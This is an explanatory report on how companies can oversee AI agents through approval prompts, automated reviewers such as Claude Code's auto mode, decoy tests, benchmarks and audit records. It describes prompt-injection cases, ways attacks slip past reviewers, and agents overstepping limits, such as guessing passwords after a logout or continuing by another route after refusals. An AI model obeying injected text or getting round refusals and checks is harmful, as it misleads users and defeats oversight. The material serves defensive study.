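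The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. This suggests they read some things more closely than others. However, people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design, and they rarely have a similar reason to reject a command that lists files.

Users' settings show more directly that many find the prompts a nuisance. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so nobody was reviewing individual actions in those sessions.

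### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the analysis plan was recorded before the main data collection. In the experiment, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel arrangements. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that its tasks required and 7 that went beyond them.

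One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and sent the other 10 to people to decide, including all 7 that overreached. People in the third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when the assistant asked them.

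| Action beyond the task | Every action approved by hand | Model passed it on | User's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
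| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Writing rules in advance led to weaker protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. The last column makes this group look somewhat worse than it was because it leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked. With those included, 60 percent of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved everything by hand. The reason can't be determined from this experiment. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was not a reliable sign of how well they were protected.

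The second group's results are also discouraging for systems in which a model flags risky actions and a person decides. The model correctly flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three useful actions, including a ride to the airport.

### Why the two catch rates differ

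People in Yan's first group refused about 60 percent of the overreaching actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test, but under much easier conditions. They saw only 18 requests, 7 of which were overreaching, so they encountered overreach often and had little time to get bored. They were told to supervise the assistant, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. They also read descriptions such as "Read your private messages" instead of shell commands.

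The two studies also count different things as failures. Approving a clearly dangerous command is a mistake, but someone may approve an unrequested call to the airport because they think it's a good idea. If that call is excluded, Yan's first group refused 68 percent of the overreaching actions. Some of the remaining approvals could also have been deliberate, since a traveller might want the insurance.

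Neither figure is a general catch rate for human approval. A developer who approves the maintenance agent's commands all afternoon is more like Anthropic's testers. An office manager who approves two orders a week is closer to Yan's participants, except that bad orders should be much rarer than 7 in 18.

### Too many requests

Developers' accounts suggest that the number of requests wears them down. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skim them and 21 percent approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working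 faster.

People probably overstate their care in surveys, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. Even so, 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Focusing on these requests is sensible, as long as people can tell from the request that it is one of these types.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61 percent, and the small difference from other developers could easily be due to chance.

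Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company shouldn't expect a training session about past incidents to ensure close review by itself, though the finding doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

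Records of actual decisions support this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in open-source projects. Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period. The typical size of a pull request didn't change, and the rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, so neither smaller changes nor general improvement in agents seems to explain it. The researchers consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely cause. The figures don't show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

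Some people approve everything in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 83 described a weakness without demonstrating any harm. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290, and in 80 of those the user had let actions run without a prompt. The reports can't show how often approval works, because a developer who refuses a bad command has no damage to report.

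Reducing the number of approval prompts isn't enough on its own. In Yan's experiment, writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but protection got worse. The day was short, though, so fatigue may have had little time to build up, and having fewer prompts could help more for someone who gets a hundred a day.

Software that learns from past approvals could weaken human review further. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may approve the same request repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry. If the harness treats those approvals as a lasting preference, it will stop asking about actions that the user has been approving without checking.

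### Requests that hide their effect

Even an attentive person can't judge an effect that the approval prompt doesn't show. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their reports, some of which also involved automatic approval. One prompt asked for permission to run a Python setup script. Like an install command, this looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

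An approval request can also obscure a simple change with technical detail. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command, and a user who accepted to avoid reading the script would have given up later checks on that command.

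People seem to review more carefully when they can see the change itself. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to live settings without close review. This could be because reading diffs helps or because careful people are more likely to read them.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving much of the review to the end. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on files but holds every change until the user has seen the full list and accepted it. A setup script can run without prior approval, and the user then sees which files it altered. The agent can also inspect the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes remained on hold for the user to reject.

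Reviewing an agent's changes at the end doesn't work for actions that can't be undone. YoloFS can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. It also can't recall a sent email or reverse a payment. And if the final list contains 400 changed files, the reviewer may skim that too.

### Steps that are harmless alone and harmful together

Sometimes an approval request accurately describes an action that is dangerous because of earlier ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient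 and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

The researchers tested whether better prompts help. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
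|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt quoted the instruction to send only totals, then stated that the attachment contained material from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. It highlighted the earlier steps behind that statement so the reviewer could check them, but did not label the action as forbidden.

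Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Rearranging those facts may have helped more, but with only 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either kind of prompt. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

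The better prompts also led people to refuse a few more good requests and took about twice as long to read as a short description. At 100 requests a day, the median times would add up to about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest prompt. Few developers would spend that long reading prompts every day, so detailed prompts are practical only when requests are infrequent.

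The volunteers also knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were bad. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation could become the main risk when bad requests are rare. Their prompts also depend on a program that works out the combined effect from a record of the agent's steps. In a separate test, that program correctly identified 107 of 120 violations. If it misses one, the reviewer sees a false reassurance, which could be worse than a bare prompt.

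According to interviews by Salerno and colleagues, it would also help reviewers to know whether and how anyone can undo an action, and to be able to refuse an entire approach as well as a single command. One interviewee had turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether that route respected his refusals. A person who denies access to a password file may want to rule out every other way of getting the password, but can't tell the agent so with a plain "deny" button.

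### Approving purchases

No known experiment measures how many bad company orders a human approver stops. The closest evidence comes from Yan's simulated day, which included two unrequested purchases, insurance and a lounge pass. People who approved every action by hand allowed these purchases in 23 of 68 decisions, so they refused about two thirds. The purchases were small and personal, with no real money at stake. Hossain and colleagues included procurement in their scenarios but give no separate result for it.

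There is better evidence about when shoppers want to be asked. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to act as a buyer with a given profile and decide how far an agent could go without checking. In the most favourable cases, the product suited the buyer, its description answered the buyer's main concern, the price was normal and the buyer could return it. Even then, participants refused to let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments, and in 33 of those they wanted it to confirm first. The sample was small and included two of the researchers.

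People also disagreed considerably about when an agent should ask them, so one rule for every shopper would ask some too often and others too rarely. Shimizu and colleagues could predict a person's choices fairly well from 30 to 40 of that person's earlier judgments, but for the one person they tested on both clothes and hotels, choices about clothes predicted choices about hotels poorly. Those judgments came from people who were considering each case for a study, and approvals clicked during a busy day would be less reliable. Wanting to be asked also doesn't guarantee a good answer, since Yan's participants chose "ask" and then approved most of what came up.

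For the lamp order, a useful request would contain more than "Approve order for €1,160?" It could read:

- **You asked for:** 40 desk lamps, at most €30 each, by the end of the month
- **The agent wants to order:** 40 lamps at €29 each, €1,160 in total, from an approved supplier
- **Cheaper option:** a lamp at €24 also met your requirements, but the agent marked it as out of stock after reading a competitor's page
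- **If this is wrong:** you can return the lamps within 30 days

Ordinary code should fill in the quantities, prices and sources from the bids and the agent's logs, because an agent misled by a false claim may repeat it in its summary. The third line matters most here because it gives the manager a reason to ask the seller of the €24 lamp whether it really is out of stock.

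## Dividing decisions among fixed rules, automated reviewers and people

A request as detailed as the one for the lamps takes about half a minute to read, so the office manager can handle a few each week but not one for every action an agent takes. The company therefore has to settle most actions with fixed rules in ordinary code that allow or forbid them, or with an automated reviewer like the one in Claude Code, and hold only the rest for a named person.

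### Assigning each action

The company can take each action in its ranked inventory, ask these questions in order, and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Would a mistake be serious, and can the agent do its job without this action? If so, forbid it by rule.
2. Can ordinary code check every condition that makes the action acceptable, and could the company bear the worst loss within those conditions? If so, allow it by rule.
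3. Could a wrong decision cause a loss that nobody can undo, or that the company couldn't easily absorb? If so, hold it for a named person.
4. Otherwise, send it to an automated reviewer.

| Decider | Can someone undo the action? | Is the rule clear? | How often does it come up? | What does delay cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that forbids | Usually not | Yes, the agent never needs it | Any frequency | Little |
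| Rule that allows | Yes, or a limit caps the loss | Yes, code can check it | Often | Possibly a lot |
| Automated reviewer | Mostly | No, it depends on the request | Often | Enough that waiting for a person would stall the work |
| Named person | Often not | No, it depends on facts the software lacks | Rarely | Little enough to wait some hours |

Some actions fit none of these rows. Suppose the purchasing agent writes 200 emails a day to suppliers. Any of them could commit the company to something, but no simple rule can recognize a commitment in free text, and nobody will read 200 emails carefully. It is better to change the action, for example by letting the agent fill in only the product and quantity in a standard request for a quote, so that ordinary code can check each email.

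A rule also has to cover every way the agent can carry out an action. Anthropic warns in its settings guide for Claude Code that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the upload when an option comes between "git" and "push". A rule attached to the agent's credential doesn't depend on how the agent writes the command.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

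In Claude Code's auto mode, most of an agent's actions never reach the automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's engineering account from early 2026, fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, along with anything covered by narrow permissions the user has set. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which a developer can inspect and reverse later. The reviewer checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

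The automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and keeps text injected into a web page from reaching the reviewer. If a page tells the agent to upload a file of passwords, the reviewer can still see that the user didn't request the upload. But if a command names job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

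Anthropic also tried changing what the reviewer read. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it was also given the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same text and reasons about it before deciding. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, some exceptions, and guidance on what counts as the user's consent. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized.

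| Anthropic's test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be 10 or 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

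When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, an action also stays blocked if the reviewer returns no verdict.

An unattended run has no user to ask. According to the engineering account, Claude Code would end such a run at the same limits, but according to the November documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A company that leaves an agent running overnight should therefore set up its own alarm for repeated blocks.

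OpenAI says the automated reviewer for its Codex agent considers only requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. Turning the reviewer on gives the agent no additional permissions. OpenAI reports that in its own use, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. The run stops after repeated refusals, partly because an agent might otherwise keep trying until it finds a request that the reviewer wrongly approves.

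### What an automated reviewer can miss

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its March 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic warned that the reviewer could allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it knew too little about the environment. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer and reports that the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent, measured on invented attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. These included a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

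In another test that Anthropic commissioned, the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the reviewer, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without one. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against them was only 0.09 percent. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the success rate was 19.03 percent with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

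A dangerous command can also look like routine setup. Willison imagines a package whose documentation tells developers to fetch model files with a second package before running the tests. If the second package steals data, the reviewer sees only an ordinary command with a plausible name. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this and wants more independent testing. Auto mode's default exceptions also let the agent install packages listed in the project's files, which an attacker may have edited, so the pre-install check described earlier is still necessary.

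The reviewer's trust in the user creates another weakness. In *Ajar* (2026), an independent comparison of defences for agents, researchers got Claude Code to propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. Auto mode refused some calls when the instruction was in the standing text that the harness gives the model, but allowed every call they presented when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is roughly what Anthropic designed it to do, since a user can authorize most actions. But if a company's software pastes a supplier's email or a client's bug report into the user's message, the supplier or client may gain the user's authority.

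### Tiers of confirmation

OpenAI and Amazon both offer options between allowing an agent's action and refusing it. OpenAI varied how closely a person supervised Operator, a web-browsing agent it launched in 2025. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. The *Operator System Card* presents these measures partly as protection against mistakes that are hard to reverse.

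The two levels in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service are user confirmation and return of control. With user confirmation, a person approves or rejects the proposed action. With return of control, the person or the company's own software takes over the step and can change its details or add information before it runs. If the purchasing agent proposes 400 lamps, return of control would let the office manager change the number to 40. With user confirmation, the manager could only reject the order, and the agent might not infer that the quantity was wrong.

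The two schemes work well together, because the company has to choose both when to involve a person and what that person can change. It also matters whether the model or the harness triggers the request for confirmation. Operator's instructions, which Willison quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, told the model to ask before submitting a purchase but not before adding items to a cart. That is a sensible place to pause, since anyone can empty a cart, but it relied on the model to ask. In a later test, OpenAI found that an updated Operator asked in 94 percent of the cases where it should have, and for every financial transaction. If the harness holds the order until someone confirms it, the request doesn't depend on the model.

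### Disagreement about what is risky

An automated reviewer can also score each action's risk and send any action above a threshold to a person. This assumes that which actions are risky has a right answer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested how far reviewers agree, using a language model in place of people. The model labelled 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. It did this in three roles, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer.

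Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures agreement among three or more labellers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious reviewer and the compliance officer agreed fairly well (0.71 on a similar measure for pairs), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). Turan had picked mostly hard cases and given the roles different attitudes, so the study's design caused some of the disagreement. Real developers might agree more or less.

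The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they disagreed on at least 42. Any threshold will therefore be too loose for the cautious reviewer or too strict for the pragmatic one. A more accurate model can't fix this, because the reviewers disagree about which actions it should allow.

The threshold also depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless question. Turan treated letting a forbidden action through as 50 times as bad. At that ratio, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that an action should be forbidden is above 2 percent, and at ten to one the threshold rises to 10 percent. With Turan's weights and his set of hard cases, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person.

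Each company has to choose its own threshold. It could have two or three people who would bear the consequences independently label the same hundred of its agent's actions. The company can probably write rules for the actions they agree on. If they disagree about a serious action, it should name one person to decide, because otherwise the answer will depend on who is on duty.

### Combining a reviewer and a person

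Adding a person to an automated reviewer can make decisions slightly safer or far less safe, depending on whose decision is final. This comparison uses the catch rates from Anthropic's test, 89 percent for the reviewer and 13.6 percent for a person, and assumes that their verdicts are statistically independent.

If either the automated reviewer or the person can block an action, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it. The reviewer misses 11 percent of dangerous actions and the person misses 86.4 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss about 9.5 percent (0.11 × 0.864), so together they stop about 90.5 percent.

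Now suppose the person sees only the actions the reviewer has blocked and may override the block. A dangerous action is stopped only if the reviewer blocks it and the person upholds the block. That happens for 0.89 × 0.136, or 12.1 percent, of dangerous actions.

| Arrangement | Stopped, assuming independence | Stopped, using the actual overlap in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 89.0% | 89.0% |
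| Either can block | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Person may override the reviewer's blocks | 12.1% | 13.0% |

The 12.1 percent is probably too pessimistic, because a person consulted only about blocked actions is in a different position from Anthropic's testers. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the reviewer would block about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The person would get 49 requests instead of 10,000 and know that the reviewer had flagged each one, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. In Yan's simulated day, people refused about 54 percent of the overreaching actions that a model passed on to them. At that rate, the reviewer and the person together would stop 48 percent of the dangerous actions.

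Turan also simulated a reviewer who tires. When the reviewer's accuracy began to fall after 25 requests, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42 percent if the reviewer checked 64 percent of actions. Turan assumed this decline instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that asking less often can be safer if people tire in roughly this way.

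Even an attentive person can't raise the catch rate by overriding blocks, because every override of a correct block lets a dangerous action through. The automated reviewer alone catches 89 percent of dangerous actions, and to keep the combined rate at 84 percent, the person would have to uphold more than 94 percent of the correct blocks. Overrides are useful for allowing the 40 harmless actions that were blocked, though the agent can often find another way to do those. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can override most blocks by naming the exact action, but no message can override the block on certain actions, including sending private data outside. To send the data, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

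It is also wrong to assume that people and automated reviewers make mistakes independently, because they tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's testers refused 14.6 percent of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. Some commands probably look more dangerous than others. If a malicious package has an ordinary name, the command to install it may look harmless to both. A second check adds more when it uses different information, such as when a person phones the supplier while the software reads the invoice.

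### Six decisions for the two agents

The table applies the procedure to the company's purchasing and maintenance agents. A request is not approved if nobody answers it. Otherwise, a fraudster could get a request approved by sending it when nobody is likely to respond, such as on a Friday evening.

| Action | Who or what decides | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| First order from a new supplier | The keeper of the supplier records approves the supplier, then the office manager approves the order | The order lapses after two working days, and the agent looks for an approved supplier |
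| Changed bank details | A named person in accounts, after phoning the supplier | The old details stay on file, and payments to that supplier wait |
| Repeat order | A fixed rule allows it within limits; the office manager decides the rest | An order outside the limits lapses after two working days |
| Package from an unknown registry | A fixed rule refuses it; a named developer can add the package to the company's own registry | The agent works without the package and reports what it couldn't finish |
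| Staging deployment | An automated reviewer, with a credential that works only in the test account | The deployment stays blocked, and the agent reports it |
| Production deletion | A fixed rule forbids it; two named administrators can lift the ban together | The ban stays in force |

A person should approve the first order from any seller, because such orders are rare and the agent's logs can't establish whether the seller is genuine. Waiting for approval usually does little harm, but some orders have a deadline, such as lamps that must arrive by the end of the month. The agent should request approval early enough to leave time to use another supplier, and each approver needs a deputy to cover holidays.

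When a supplier's bank details change, the system should hold the payment as well as keep the old account on file. If the supplier really has moved banks, a payment to the old account may fail or go astray. Holding the payment could annoy the supplier or incur a late fee, but that is much less harmful than sending €10,000 to a fraudster.

The rule for repeat orders might allow the same lamp from the same supplier, in no larger a quantity than last time and at a price no more than 5 percent higher. For a €24 lamp, that means up to €25.20. The rule should also require three weeks between orders, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't buy the same lamps every hour. The spending caps still apply to these orders.

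The maintenance agent rarely has a good reason to use an unknown registry, so a rule can block such requests. Auto mode blocks installations that bypass a company's own registry, but only if the settings or the user specify that the company has one. A network limit applies whether or not that information is provided. The developer considering an exception can check the package before copying it in, without approving the whole registry.

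Deployments to staging happen many times a day, and the scripts that carry them out vary too much for a simple rule. Mistakes there do little harm as long as the test account holds no client data, so an automated reviewer is a reasonable choice. But the credential has to restrict commands to staging, because the reviewer shouldn't have to work out which environment a command will affect. The PocketOS agent guessed wrong about that, and a reviewer that can't see tool results might do no better.

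Deleting the production database is the clearest case for a ban. Auto mode blocks irreversible deletions by default, but a user can clear this block by naming the action, so the company still needs the ban in its cloud policy. Before lifting the ban, the two administrators should each confirm which database the request names and check that a recent backup can be restored. If one of them is away for a week, the deletion waits and the company pays for a week of unneeded storage.

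## Testing the controls, keeping records and recovering

A ban on deleting the production database helps only if the cloud platform enforces it for every key the agent might find. A developer can check this by creating an empty database under the same ban and asking the agent to delete it. The company can test most of its other controls the same way, using something that looks real to the agent but does no harm if the control fails.

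### Decoys and ordinary tasks

To test the package checks, a developer can put a decoy package in a test copy of the company's registry, under a name similar to a popular package's. Its install script only adds a line to a log, which shows that the agent's machine ran it. The decoy has to stay off public registries because strangers might install it, as they did with the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

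A fake supplier needs a small website and a mailbox that staff control. Its listing can contain a hidden instruction, a certificate number that nobody issued, or a false claim that a rival's lamp is out of stock. Its invoice can list a new bank account for payment, which the company secretly owns. The developer can also leave a test credential, like the decoys in Hartman's broker design, in a settings file where an agent trying to get around a refusal might find it. Any attempt to use the credential raises an alert.

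The company should decide in advance what counts as a failure and have ordinary code detect it, for example from the log line or the alert. Installing the decoy package counts as a failure even if the agent reports it afterward.

To learn what an agent does when it gets stuck, the company needs test tasks with an obstacle, such as a login that fails halfway through. Decoys planted by a pretend outsider don't reveal much about this. In its July 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests), Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.8 in every setting it measured. But Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, and an early version guessed passwords after a service accidentally logged it out.

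An agent that refuses everything would pass all these tests, so the company also needs to test it on ordinary tasks to measure false alarms. Some of these tasks should look suspicious but be legitimate, such as paying a real supplier that has changed banks or installing a genuine security fix released yesterday. If the agent completes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks before a new control is added and 70 afterwards, staff will probably look for ways around the control.

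The people who approve requests need testing too. An occasional decoy order in the office manager's queue shows whether the manager reads requests before approving them. The manager should know that such tests happen.

The company should run all of these tests in an environment with no real keys and a tightly limited network, since several of the 2026 breaches began as tests. It should repeat them after every change of model, harness or permission. Bagmar and Saraf's results changed sharply when they moved the same model to another harness. A provider may also update a hosted model without the customer changing anything, so a short version of the tests is worth running every month.

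### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent doesn't install the decoy package in any of the ten runs. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For ten runs, the bound is about 26 percent, so an agent that installs the decoy one time in four could still pass by luck.

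| Independent runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

When a test has no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, unless the test is very small. Even a 1 percent failure rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

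Running one decoy 300 times bounds the failure rate for that decoy only. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. A company with time for 300 runs will therefore learn more from many different decoys than from repeating a few.

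The bounds also don't cover attacks that weren't tested. An agent that rejects 300 misspelled package names may still install a correctly named package with a known vulnerability, as every agent in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment did.

### What security benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks offer far more attacks than one company could write. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill or planning a trip in a simulated environment. The agent's tools change that environment, and some of the text it reads contains an injected instruction. AgentDojo measures the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

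Anthropic says that its models' scores on most public benchmarks of this kind are now too close to perfect to be useful for comparing the models. It now reports results on a newer benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with the British and US government AI institutes and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that worked against several models.

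| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic compared its own models with competitors' models, which it tested as their makers offer them to the public, with or without extra safeguards. Newer models have come out since July. The number of attempts matters a lot, because a single attempt succeeded only 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5.

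Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks overstates its safety because a real attacker can reword an attack that fails. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns AgentDojo into a test that rewords attacks automatically. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier injections and how often each one worked, guesses what kind of defence is in use, and writes a new injection. The program tries it on the agent, adds the result to the list and repeats. The model has no access to the agent's code and is not told which defence the agent uses.

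In tests on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but adapted attacks got past four of them. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. A filter called PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks but let through 28 percent of the adapted ones. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones, but any filter that recognizes familiar wording has the same weakness.

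Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests were much easier to exploit. "Pay €960 to supplier 14" specifies the action and its details. "Pay the attached invoice" leaves the details to the invoice. Attacks succeeded most often on requests like "do whatever the supplier's email asks", which leave the action open too, so an injected instruction can pass for the task itself. A company's tests should therefore use requests as vague as those its staff write.

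Tests should also use the same tools as the deployed agent. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts when it was coding and 29.7 percent when it was using a browser. Different attackers wrote the two sets of attacks, which may explain part of the gap. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios tested. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the company will face, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios.

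### Records that can reconstruct an action

Some failures will get past the tests. To work out what happened, the company needs at least six things for each order or release.

| What to keep | For the lamp order | For a new version of the application |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The office manager's message, including the €30 limit | The developer's instruction |
| The text the agent read | Every supplier page and email, as it was at that moment | The bug report, package documentation and error messages |
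| The call | Supplier, product, quantity and price | The exact command and a hash of the code |
| The identity used | The ordering program's credential | The maintenance agent's token |
| The approver | The manager, the time and what the screen showed | The automated tests or reviewer, and the verdict |
| The result | The shop's confirmation and the delivery count | The platform's reply and the version that went live |

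The company should add the versions of the model, harness and policy, because it may want to rerun the task.

The records should include a copy of the text the agent read, even though there is a lot of it. Suppose the company pays €29 a lamp and someone later asks why it didn't buy the one at €24. If the records contain only the order, they show that it was valid and within the limit, but not that the agent had read a page where a competitor claimed the cheaper lamp was out of stock. A link to that page isn't enough, because the competitor can change it.

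A program outside the sandbox should write the records to a place where the agent can't edit or delete them. After OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, researchers used an outside copy, the wiki's edit history, to rebuild the deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Full records also contain passwords and client data, so the program should mask credentials, and only a few people should be able to read the rest.

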